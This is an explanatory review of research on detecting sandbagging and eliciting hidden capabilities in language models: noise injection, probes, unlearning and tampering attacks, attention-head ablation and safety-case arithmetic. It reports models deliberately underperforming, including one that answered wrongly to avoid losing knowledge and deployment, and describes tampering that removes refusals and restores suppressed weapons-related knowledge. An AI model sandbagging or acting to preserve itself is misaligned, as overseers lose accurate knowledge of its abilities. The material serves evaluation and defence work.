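### Random noise in the weights

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that a model needs an extra mechanism to hide an ability, and that a small amount of random noise might break this mechanism before it breaks the ability. An honest model has no such mechanism, so noise should only lower its performance.

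They replaced each weight $w$ with

$$w' = w + \varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. They raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in 100 steps, because larger noise made the models incoherent, and tested the model at each step. They ran this sweep five times with fresh noise. The result is an improvement ratio, $\phi = m/b$, where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score at any noise level.

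The models underperformed for one of three reasons. Some had a prompt telling them to get answers wrong, and two were password-locked. The last, Mistral Large, read a note that gave it a reason to do badly. The table shows a selection of the results:

| Model | Cause of underperformance | Test | Ratio when honest | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | Prompt | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
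| Mistral-7B | Prompt | WMDP | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt | WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Prompt | MMLU | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Password lock | GSM8K | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | Password lock | WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large | Developer's note | 30 GSM8K problems | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Noise helped the underperforming version more than the honest one on every model and test tried. But a high ratio doesn't mean the ability came back in full. A model that rises from 5% to 25% has a ratio of 5, yet on a four-option test it may only have gone from choosing wrong answers to guessing. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10 was possible only because the model started below 10%.

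Taking the best of many scores also inflates the ratio. Suppose an honest model gets half of 100 questions right on average. If 500 noisy versions were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best would score about 65% by luck, a ratio of 1.3. The scores in a real sweep are not independent, and the highest ratio for an honest model was 1.14. An evaluator should still retest the best noisy version on new questions before drawing a conclusion.

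The Mistral Large experiment is the most realistic of the three because nobody told the model to underperform. It was instructed to do its best, but then read a developer's note that a model scoring above 5% at arithmetic would not be deployed and would lose its knowledge of the subject. It solved two-thirds of the problems, about 30 percentage points less than when the note penalized low scores instead. It wrote in its reasoning that it was answering incorrectly to stay within the limit. Two noisy versions of the model solved all 30 problems and did not mention the note's incentives. Luck is not a plausible explanation, since a model that solves two-thirds of such problems would get all 30 right about once in 200,000 tries.

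The setting was fragile, though. Mistral Large returned to full performance when Tice and colleagues removed a phrase in its instructions about its answers being monitored. They also wrote the model's earlier steps for it, so that it always read the note. An evaluator who could read the model's reasoning would not have needed noise to detect the underperformance.

### Weaker results from later noise tests

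In 82% of single sweeps, the underperforming model gained more than any honest version had. The rate was 58% on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its reasoning. Even at that lower rate, if sweeps were independent, the chance that none of five would show such a gain is only about 1%. A null result would therefore be quite informative for models that behave the same way, but later tests suggest that other models often don't.

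After the auditing exercise, Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise to Cedar and Oak, the two underperforming models. The average ratio of the score with noise to the score without it was 1.09 on tests where the models were holding back, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 55%, and 1.04 where they were performing well. The method would have been hard to use in the exercise because scores also tended to rise when the models had the password and were not holding back. A single demonstration had restored both models' full performance.

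The same researchers found ratios of about 2 in models that underperformed because of a prompt, so the cause of the underperformance seems to matter. A little damage may be enough to stop a model from following one instruction. The red team trained Cedar to copy the probabilities a weaker model gives to each possible answer, and the effects of that training may be harder to disrupt without also harming the ability.

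Niyigaba and colleagues also had mixed results. Under a prompt to underperform, noise raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27% to 56% but slightly lowered gpt-oss-20b's. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 41% across five runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. With noise, the password-locked Mistral models still scored near 16%, below random guessing, and the circuit-broken ones still scored at or near zero.

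Those results seem to contradict the ratio of 3.12 that Tice and colleagues found on a locked Mistral. One possible reason is that Tice's team chose the best noise level using the test itself, while Niyigaba and colleagues chose their settings on separate MMLU questions. A noise level that works on one test may not work on another, and an evaluator who searches every level is more likely to find one that works.

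If a model does not improve under noise, that is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks the skill. Noise reveals a hidden skill only if it disrupts the suppression more than the skill, and a difficult skill may be more fragile than the suppression. Tice and colleagues name programming and software engineering as important next tests for this reason. Five sweeps may also be too few, because scores were still rising at 100 random draws.

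Evaluators can afford more draws on short questions. The computing for Tice's whole study cost about $2,600. Testing agents costs much more. Five sweeps of 100 noise levels on 20 cyber tasks would take 10,000 runs, or around $100,000 at the AI Security Institute's average of about $10 a run.

The evaluator needs permission to change the weights but doesn't need to see them, so a developer could run the test for an outside team without handing over the model. The largest model in these studies was Mistral Large, with about 120 billion weights. All of the models have published weights and are well behind the leading models of 2026.

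### Reading activations without changing them

Evaluators can also look for signs of hidden ability in the activations. After the exercise, Taylor and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to distinguish a model told to underperform from one told to do its best. The probes gave higher readings for Cedar than for an honest comparison model on capture-the-flag and tic-tac-toe, but missed its underperformance on the reasoning puzzles. They missed Oak's underperformance altogether, and their readings for Oak were no different when it had the password.

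The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to interpret. Some of the features most active in Cedar and Oak related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. But during the tests, the most active feature in the original, honest Llama model related to refusing unethical requests, even though the model refused nothing. An evaluator could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging. The team was divided on whether the method would have helped.

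Even an accurate probe would show only that a model may be holding back, not how well it could perform. To find that out, the evaluator has to change something and measure the score again. Taylor and colleagues suggest switching off the suspicious features as a future test.

### Suppressed and removed knowledge

Some developers try to make a model safer by deleting dangerous knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning may *remove* the knowledge, so that the model would have to learn the subject again almost from nothing, or only *suppress* it, leaving the information in the weights, where a small change can bring it back. Both can produce a low score on an ordinary test, but only removal supports an inability argument for a model whose weights might leak.

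Che, Casper and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They used eight unlearning methods to target biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and saved eight versions of the model from each method. Adding a model that another team had published gave them 65.

They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five searched for a prompt that would work on any question. The other six tampered with the model:

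- two altered its internal computations, one at the point where the model turns the prompt into numbers and the other at later stages
- one pruned the model by deleting some of its weights
- one fine-tuned it on general encyclopaedia text
- two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one using LoRA and the other changing all the weights.

The table gives the percentage correct on the biology part of WMDP for the best version from each of five of the eight methods. Random guessing would score about 25%. The last column gives a separate score out of 10 for conversation quality.

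| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting had the best overall balance between removing biology knowledge and keeping other skills. The best prompt attack raised its score by only 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40. An outside evaluator limited to prompts would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

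The fine-tuning used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points. The examples were passages from biology papers and could have taught the model something, but one step is very unlikely to teach most of what a model needs for a broad biology test. For most of these methods, the knowledge was therefore almost certainly suppressed.

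TAR resisted most of the fine-tuning, so it may come closer to removing dangerous capabilities. But it also removed much else, and the model could barely hold a conversation afterwards.

An evaluator can get a clearer answer by comparing the treated model with a similar one that never learned the subject. Let $n_t$ be the number of training steps the treated model needs to reach a given score, and $n_0$ the number the other model needs with the same data. A ratio $n_t/n_0$ near 1 suggests that the knowledge was removed, and a ratio far below 1 means that most of it is still there. Training the treated model on unrelated text is also a useful check, because any biology knowledge that comes back can't have come from that text.

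Suppressing a capability may still protect a hosted model whose users can only send prompts, since the prompt attacks recovered little from several of these models. A developer can count the suppression as a safeguard, but not as evidence that the model lacks the capability.

### Using tampering to bound unseen prompts

Tampering can be useful even when attackers will never get the weights. A developer of a hosted model has to worry about prompts that nobody has thought of yet. If tampering reliably brings out at least as much as the best prompt does, the developer can use the tampered model's score as an upper estimate of what users could obtain. Writing $s_{\text{tamper}}$ for that score and $s(p)$ for the score under prompt $p$, the hope is that

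$$s(p)\le s_{\text{tamper}}\quad\text{for every prompt } p.$$

Che and colleagues tested this by treating their five prompt attacks as if they were unknown to the developer. The better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder test, researchers connected to the AI Security Institute ran an attack whose details the rest of the team didn't know. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

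That is good support for the method, but the bound can fail. On five of the 65 models (about 8%), the private attack brought out more than fine-tuning did. The models are also far from independent, because nearly all are successive versions from eight methods applied to one small base model. On the original Llama, which had no unlearning to undo, the best prompt attack scored 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. The gap is small, but it suggests fine-tuning is better at undoing suppression than at finding the best way to use knowledge the model already shows. A developer who relies on the bound should add a margin and also include the prompt attacks.

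The other four kinds of tampering were more useful for prediction, which helps an evaluator decide which models need more testing, than for setting the bound that a safety case needs. Altering activations, pruning, and training on unrelated text tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked across models, so different attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses. When the researchers used four attacks to predict a model's worst case under prompting, adding tampering results to prompt results raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering results were less closely linked to the success of the Institute's private attack, which only pruning and training on unrelated text still predicted.

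They repeated the work on nine models, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning again usually brought out more than prompts did. Nine models were too few to establish whether the results of tampering predicted which models would be vulnerable to prompts.

If fine-tuning on text about a subject fails to raise a low score, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than a failed prompt search, at least for multiple-choice questions about facts. It is much weaker evidence that the model lacks a skill such as carrying out a long cyberattack, because training on papers would not restore that skill. Changing weights or activations requires access to the weights, except that fine-tuning can also be done through a service in which the developer trains the model on the evaluator's data.

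### How well refusals survive tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider set of attacks on newer models. It covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights and nine kinds of tampering, including ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, several kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and changes to the model's internal representation of the prompt. It tried 40 combinations of training settings for each model and attack, so that a poor choice of settings would not make a model look robust.

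They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. For each of the 21 models, including five given extra training meant to resist such attacks, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. In smaller tests, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-weight Llama model reached 0.93, so size alone didn't protect them.

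A refusal is therefore never good evidence that an open-weight model lacks an ability. Hossain and colleagues measured the loss of refusals but did not test whether tampering recovers knowledge a developer tried to remove, so their results don't extend Che's findings on unlearning.

They do show two ways in which failed tampering can mislead. First, tampering can break the model. When the researchers removed the limit on how much ability the model could lose, some attacks made Qwen3-8B much more compliant but cut its score on the general test from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged might fail a dangerous task that the original could do. Evaluators should run a general test after any change to the weights and ignore a null result if the score has fallen sharply.

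The tampering can also be too weak to reveal a defence's limits. One defence lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after a mild attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score was at least 0.82 after a stronger version of the same attack. The paper also cites a review which found that developers often report defences withstanding thousands of steps of hostile training, while the best defence in other teams' tests lasted several hundred.

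OpenAI used RL and fine-tuning in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it, but adding noise and changing activations are still mostly done by researchers working with smaller models.

### Switching off attention heads

Noise damages the whole model at random. Changing only the parts involved in holding back would be more precise, if the evaluator could find them. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for them among the model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. A large model has many attention heads in each layer.

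They gave the model the same 400 questions under two conditions, one in which it answered honestly and one in which it underperformed, and compared how the heads worked together. Their method had four steps:

1. Record every head's output just before the model answers, and measure how closely each pair of heads varies together across the questions.
2. Treat the most closely related quarter of the pairs as linked.
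3. Divide the heads into groups that work closely together in the honest condition.
4. Find the heads that lose the most links to their own group when the model underperforms.

If $k_i$ is the number of links that head $i$ has within its group, as a share of all the links it could have in the model, its score is

$$\Delta_i = k_i^{\text{underperforming}} - k_i^{\text{honest}}.$$

The researchers took the heads with the most negative scores and set their outputs to zero at the last word fragment of the prompt.

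Links within groups became less common under sandbagging in all four models, with all four grouping methods. The average drop was small, between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points, but rewording the honest prompt never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points.

Switching off the selected heads had a much larger effect. With the model still prompted to underperform, Mistral-24B's MMLU score rose from 24% to 53%, and Qwen3-32B's from 27% to 65%. Switching off the same number of random heads left both scores roughly unchanged. Across all four models, honest performance fell by at most 1.25 points. The selected heads were not simply unimportant, since their outputs were slightly larger than average and switching off other heads with outputs of similar size did not have the same effect. This step uses no demonstrations.

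A second version does train on correct examples. It starts with the selected heads switched off and learns a few new numbers for each one, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The table compares this version with the other methods. The prompting column shows the better result from prefilling or including five examples in the prompt, and the fine-tuning column shows the better result from LoRA or full fine-tuning. The first four rows are MMLU scores.

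| Model | Prompting | Noise | Fine-tuning | Trained heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, prompted to underperform | 30.8 | 33.0 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 73.0 | 56.5 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 51.3 | 45.9 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 27.8 | 40.7 | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| Password-locked Mistral (base) | 57.8 | 15.6 | 39.2 | 52.3 |
| Password-locked Mistral (instruct) | 51.4 | 15.5 | 21.5 | 51.6 |
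| Circuit-broken Mistral (base) | 60.8 | 0.0 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Circuit-broken Mistral (instruct) | 28.1 | 0.1 | 34.0 | 39.2 |

Training the heads gave the highest score on five of the eight models, though its lead on one of them was negligible. Its main advantage is consistency, since it was never more than 6 points behind the best method, while prompting and fine-tuning each fell at least 30 points behind on at least one model. Its scores also varied less between runs than those from full fine-tuning. The advantage over fine-tuning may shrink with more data, since full fine-tuning did slightly better with Qwen on MMLU once both methods had sixteen demonstrations.

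### Where the honest condition comes from

In the first four rows, the researchers controlled the underperformance with a prompt, so they could get honest behaviour by changing the prompt. A real evaluator wouldn't know how to get honest behaviour. A password-locked model would behave honestly if given the password, but an evaluator who had the password could simply use it.

Niyigaba and colleagues therefore used the locked model without its password as the underperforming condition. As a stand-in for the honest condition, they used the same model with the opening of its answer prefilled, which recovers part of the hidden ability without examples or training. They hoped this partly honest model would differ enough from the underperforming one to show which heads matter.

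Switching off the selected heads worked, but it added little where prefilling had already done well. It brought the two password-locked models to 57.6% and 51.4%, about the same as the best prompting method. The gain was clearer on the circuit-broken instruct model, where prefilling scored 25.4% and switching off heads scored 36.8%, so the method can do better than the reference it starts from.

They also tried it on five other models trained to underperform, mostly to compare it with choosing heads by how much their activations changed. Their method did better on all five. Its scores ranged from 87% on a model called Willow and 81% on Cedar to 27% on a locked coding model and 11% on a locked mathematics model. Switching off heads at the end of the prompt may change a one-letter answer but have much less influence over a long solution. They did not try the method on Oak, which underperformed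 on only one test.

A null result from this method is difficult to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the prefilled opening may not have produced any honest behaviour to compare with. In the second case the two conditions are nearly the same, so the evaluator would be switching off heads more or less at random. A null result therefore means little unless prefilling has already raised the score, which would itself show that the model was holding something back. The method is more useful for measuring how much further a partly revealed ability goes than for showing that an ability is absent.

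It also needs more access than noise does, because someone has to record each head's output and switch off particular heads while the model runs. A developer can do this, but an outside evaluator would need the weights or the developer's help. All the models in the study were open-weight, and the largest was Llama-3.3-70B.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) offers an explanation of how abilities are suppressed in models built to underperform, and acknowledges that the explanation "cuts both ways". An evaluator who knows where in the network this suppression happens can aim an edit there, but a developer who wanted to hide an ability could use the same knowledge to spread the suppression more widely.

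## How several techniques combine in one safety case

No elicitation technique can support an inability argument by itself, because each can fail to elicit an ability the model has. But the techniques don't all fail for the same reasons, so a developer can use one to find abilities that another misses. Goemans and colleagues leave to future research the question of how several pieces of inadequate evidence might together be adequate. The answer depends largely on how likely the techniques are to miss the same ability.

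### What each technique needs and what can defeat it

| Technique | What testers need | Cause of a low score that it addresses | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Correct demonstrations, permission to train, little compute | Sandbagging, refusals, unfamiliar formats | The demonstrations are worse than the model's own best strategy, or come from the wrong area |
| Reinforcement learning | A reliable grader, permission to train, more compute | Good strategies that nobody demonstrated | The model almost never succeeds at first, by chance or on purpose |
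| Tools and scaffolding | Engineering time, but no weights | Missing tools, no feedback, formatting errors | Someone builds a better scaffold |
| Longer runs and more attempts | Compute and a way to recognise success | Runs that end too soon, rare successes | A model that holds back can do so every time |
| Prompting | Only the ability to send text | Badly worded or misunderstood tasks | Testers can try only a few of the possible prompts |
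| Helpful-only version | The developer's cooperation | Refusals | The model hides ability without refusing |
| Fine-tuning on subject text | Relevant documents, permission to train, little compute | Suppressed knowledge | Text restores facts but not practical skills |
| Noise in the weights | Permission to alter weights, many test runs | Fragile suppression | Noise destroys the skill before the suppression |
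| Switching off attention heads | Weights, activations and an honest version to compare with | Suppression that depends on a few heads | No honest version is available |

A developer gains most by combining techniques that fail for different reasons. A few mediocre demonstrations can produce the first successes for reinforcement learning (RL) to reinforce, and RL can then improve the model beyond those demonstrations. Prompting a helpful-only version of the model takes less effort, but the prompting and the helpful-only training can both fail if the model sandbags without refusing.

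According to Redwood Research, the combination that takes less work may be enough when a model underperforms on many kinds of task, for example because it is generally reluctant to cause harm. Helpful-only training will probably remove this underperformance if it includes some dangerous tasks. But a sandbagging model might underperform only on the few tasks that matter most, which general training may never correct. The developer then has to train the model on the tested task or argue that sandbagging is unlikely.

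Several kinds of evidence can suggest that a model is not sandbagging. The model may be unable to work out a sandbagging strategy when asked for one. Its scores may follow the trend set by earlier models, and it may do worse on harder problems, as expected. Holding back on a few tasks risks leaving a conspicuous dip in the model's scores, while holding back on many gives ordinary training more chances to correct the behavior. This evidence is much weaker for unfamiliar abilities, such as fooling a probe that monitors the model's activations, because nobody knows what score to expect.

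### A sample argument

Suppose a developer will run a model on its own servers, with the weights secured. The developer makes a narrower version of the cyber template's claim C3.1: for six months after release, the model will not enable a technical non-expert with $1,000 and a few weeks to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

The test is a set of 100 exercises in finding flaws in software. Apprentices find 50 of the flaws on average, and non-experts with web search find 12. With the best elicitation, the model finds 22. Using the template's numbering and invented results, the argument might look like this:

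| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5.1: the exercises predict real skill | Outside experts build them from flaws disclosed after the model's training ended | Real systems are larger and messier | Experts use the scores to forecast results on five real systems, and the forecasts hold up |
| C5.2: 50 flaws marks apprentice level | Thirty apprentices and thirty non-experts take the test | People try less hard in a study than in a real attack | Prizes for high scores, and a safety margin |
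| C6.x: the tests cover the ways a non-expert would use the model | The model works alone as an agent, and non-experts also work with it | Someone publishes a ready-made hacking agent | The developer tests public agents and watches for new ones |
| C7.1: the model scores below apprentice level | 22 flaws alone, 19 with a non-expert | Mistakes in running or scoring the test | An independent team reads the records and rescores them |
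| C8.1: the testers tried hard enough | Two teams build scaffolds; 100 attempts per exercise; fine-tuning on public vulnerability reports, followed by RL | A better method appears later | The claim expires after six months, and the margin allows for progress |
| C8.2: the model did not sandbag | Training on correct examples of every type of exercise; RL; the same methods tested on models known to hide ability | The model hides ability in a way that the test models did not | Test models with several different ways of hiding it |
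| C8.x: nothing else lowered the score | The model passes easy exercises that use the same tools | A fault that affects only long runs | Testers inspect a sample of the longest runs |

The model gets credit for a flaw if any version of it succeeds in any of 100 attempts. At the AI Security Institute's average of $10 a run, 100 attempts cost about $1,000. Testing one version on all the flaws takes 10,000 runs and costs about $100,000.

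In the original template, one fine-tuning result supports both C8.1 and C8.2. In this version, a critic who shows that the vulnerability reports made poor training examples still has to explain why two scaffolds and RL found so little. The RL result isn't fully independent of the fine-tuning, since RL starts from the fine-tuned model and poor fine-tuning could hold it back. The developer could reduce this dependence by also running RL from the original model.

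RL can also fail if a sandbagging model avoids promising attempts, because training then never reinforces them. Redwood Research suggests that people tell the model which strategy to try and check that it does so. A developer could automate this with one model that proposes strategies as a thoughtful person would and another that checks how competently the tested model carries them out. If the tested model's work is suspiciously poor, a person writes better actions for it to train on.

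Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly, so outside experts write the exercises here. An overall score can also hide a dangerous strength. If all 22 flaws were in the control software of power stations, a non-expert might match an apprentice against that one kind of target. The developer should therefore report results for each type of system.

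### What zero successes can show

Sometimes a single success would be enough to cause concern, and the agent never succeeds. Suppose that it fails $n$ independent runs at an exercise, and that its true chance of success per run is $p$. The probability of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

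The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of the agent failing every run would be less than 5%. The last column of the table assumes that the true rate equals the bound and that an attacker makes 100 attempts.

| Failed runs | Upper bound on success rate | Approximation, 3/n | Attacker's chance of at least one success |
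|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If testers make only as many attempts as the attacker could, and all of them fail, the attacker could still have a 95% chance of success. To bring that figure below 10%, testers need about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker. In the example of 100 attempts at $10 each, that costs roughly $28,000 per exercise.

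The bound applies only to the model version, scaffold, prompts and token limit that the testers used, because changing any of these can change $p$. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws in Meta's original tests, but 71% in a single attempt with Google's Naptime scaffold. More runs with the original set-up would have made the estimate of the lower score more precise, but would not have revealed the higher one. More runs also don't help if the model recognises the test and deliberately fails, because it can fail every run.

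The bound also doesn't extend automatically to other tasks. Ten failed runs on each of ten exercises make 100 failures, but runs on the same exercise tend to fail for the same reason. If the model either always or never solves a given exercise, the testers have only ten independent results, and the upper bound on the share of similar exercises it can solve is 26%, not 3%. Even the 26% bound assumes that the ten exercises are a random sample of those the developer cares about, but real attackers choose their own targets.

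Few tests end with no successes. One success in a large number of runs, $n$, raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two raise it to about $6.3/n$.

### Adding a second null result

Suppose that, before testing, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous ability. Fine-tuning brings out such an ability 80% of the time when it is present, RL does so 70% of the time, and neither ever gives a false alarm. If fine-tuning finds nothing, the chance that the ability is present falls to

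$$\frac{0.2\times 0.2}{0.2\times 0.2+0.8}\approx 4.8\%.$$

If RL also finds nothing, and its misses are independent of those from fine-tuning, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.2\times 0.3}{0.2\times 0.2\times 0.3+0.8}\approx 1.5\%.$$

The misses may not be independent, because an ability that is hard to bring out by fine-tuning may also be hard to bring out by RL. If RL catches only a quarter of the abilities that fine-tuning missed, the 0.3 becomes 0.75 and the result is 3.6%. RL could still have a 70% detection rate overall if it finds about 81% of the abilities that fine-tuning also finds. The developer therefore can't tell from RL's overall rate how much it adds.

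The starting estimate matters as well:

| Chance before testing | After fine-tuning fails | After RL also fails, independent misses | After RL also fails, correlated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 5.7% | 13.0% |

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a general rule for the value of additional evidence. Let $C$ be the claim that the ability is absent, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the null results from fine-tuning and RL. Then

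$$\frac{P(C\mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C\mid E_1)}=\frac{P(E_2\mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2\mid E_1)}.$$

The RL result adds most when, given the fine-tuning result, it is likely if the claim is true and unlikely if it is false. In the example, testers who know that fine-tuning failed already give RL about a 97% chance of failing if the misses are independent, and 99% if they are correlated. A second null result is therefore less surprising if the misses are correlated, and supports the claim less.

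Techniques that share a scaffold, a grader or a set of examples are likely to miss the same capabilities. A model that recognises evaluations could also defeat several techniques at once. A separate team with its own tools is therefore likely to add more than another training run by the same team. The developer should also check what RL elicits from models where fine-tuning has already failed, because only those cases show how well RL makes up for fine-tuning's failures.

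### Positive controls

The detection rates in this example are invented. A developer can estimate real ones by testing each technique on positive controls, which are models the developer has built to hide an ability, such as password-locked models. If a technique can't reveal an ability that is known to be there, its failure to find one in the real model is little evidence that the ability is absent.

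Redwood Research recommends repeating such experiments with several ways of hiding ability and several differences between testing and deployment. In the sample argument, the developer could choose a kind of software flaw that the model about to be released already finds easily, then make copies of the model that hide this skill. Some would show the skill only when given a password, others would read a note giving them a reason to fail, and others would learn to copy a weaker model's answers. The developer should also include honest copies to count false alarms, and the elicitation team shouldn't know which copies are hiding the skill.

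Testing a technique on only a few controls leaves its detection rate very uncertain. If it succeeds on 8 out of 10, the 95% range for that rate runs from about 44% to 97%. At the low end, one null result would reduce a 20% starting estimate only to 12%, compared with 4.8% at a detection rate of 80%. Even 10 successes out of 10 are consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as for failed runs. A developer would need 59 controls without a miss to lower that bound to 5%. The controls would also have to be substantially different, since 59 with almost the same password lock would provide little evidence about any other mechanism.

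Redwood Research points out limits that more controls can't remove. Purpose-built models may not resemble natural ones, and a very capable model might sandbag in the control experiment. Researchers can also only hide and recover abilities they have already seen, so controls can't show whether a technique would reveal an ability that nobody has observed.

Controls are more convincing when a good theory also explains why the method works. Redwood's theory is that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, much like "do not refuse", so a few training examples should be enough to teach it. If fine-tuning removes many kinds of underperformance equally quickly, that supports the theory and makes it less important that any one control closely resemble a natural sandbagger.

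### Safety margins

The imaginary model found 22 flaws, and the apprentice mark is 50. That looks like a wide gap, but the developer has to allow for what the test could have missed. With 100 exercises, 22 successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%. Suppose that in the worst positive control the same elicitation recovered only 80% of the hidden performance, and that the developer expects better methods to add 8 points within six months. The highest plausible score is then

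$$\frac{30}{0.8}+8 = 45.5.$$

That leaves a margin of only 4.5 points. If the worst control had recovered 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would have been about 51 and the claim would have failed, even though the model's own score was the same.

The calculation assumes that the model hides its ability no better than the worst-case control did. No margin is wide enough for a model that hides far more, so the developer has to guard against sandbagging mainly by training the model on the tested task and using controls to show that such training works.

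A developer without enough margin can make a weaker claim. According to Barrett and colleagues, someone might have little confidence that a model poses no cyber risk, but much more confidence that the chance of an attack costing more than a stated amount is below a stated percentage. The developer can also shorten the period the claim covers. If the 8 points of expected progress arrived evenly, a three-month claim would have to allow for only 4 of them.

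### Confidence in the whole argument

Even a small part of a safety case contains several claims, and doubts about them add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyber template with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. If the parts are independent, the calculation is

$$0.95^{1/7}\approx 0.993.$$

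They got the same figure by adding the doubts, which allows about 0.7% doubt for each part. With 90% confidence in every part, confidence in the whole would be only 48%. They expect a complete safety case to be harder still, because it has many more parts. The figures improve if separate lines of evidence support the same claim, since not every line has to hold. The sample argument tries to provide such evidence for C8.1 and C8.2.

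Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate probabilities for the template's defeaters. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. In place of human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned to 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process ended when the estimates were close together, or after five rounds.

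| Defeater | Estimated chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| D8.1: some attackers keep their improvements secret | 62% |
| D8.2: attackers have better training data than the evaluators | 73% |
| D8.3: a scheming model gets round fine-tuning | 19% |

If the three were independent, there would be about an 8% chance that none of them held. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to mitigate most of the template's defeaters in a finished safety case, so this isn't an estimate of how often a real one would fail. The exact percentages also deserve little weight. The results varied by only 4 to 7 points when the researchers repeated the process, but every expert was the same model, so their agreement shows consistency more than accuracy. The panel was better calibrated than human forecasts on 100 general questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but few people would expect that to carry over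 to hidden abilities in AI models.

The more practical part of their proposal is to have people who want to find defeaters search for them. A company writing a safety case for its own product has an incentive to conclude that the product is safe, so Barrett and colleagues suggest that it first ask employees outside the project to attack the argument, and then ask independent reviewers to do the same. They mention outside reviewers of a missile defence system who found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they did not set out to confirm that the system was safe.

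### Whether evaluations can set an upper bound at all

Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that work of this kind can never establish an upper bound on what a model can do, because testers who see a model fail have no principled way to know whether they elicited its best performance. The Naptime result is one of their examples.

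They also point out that models can learn from material in their prompt or from earlier steps of a task. A model that narrowly fails at each part of an attack might pick up the missing skills while attempting the whole attack. This is a serious problem for proxy tasks that test each part separately, and a good reason to include some long exercises that cover the attack from start to finish.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse, evaluators don't have to find everything a model could do, only what attackers could get it to do. Evaluators could in principle assess this if they were better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, perhaps because they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. That advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps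 not states, and that evaluations in 2024 very probably missed important threats.

Redwood Research's essay on when elicitation bounds risk offers an answer to Barnett and Thiergart, though it isn't a direct reply. It defines a capability evaluation as one that sets an upper bound on how badly particular models could behave in a particular deployment. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart concede something close to this limited bound, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether today's evaluators are good enough.

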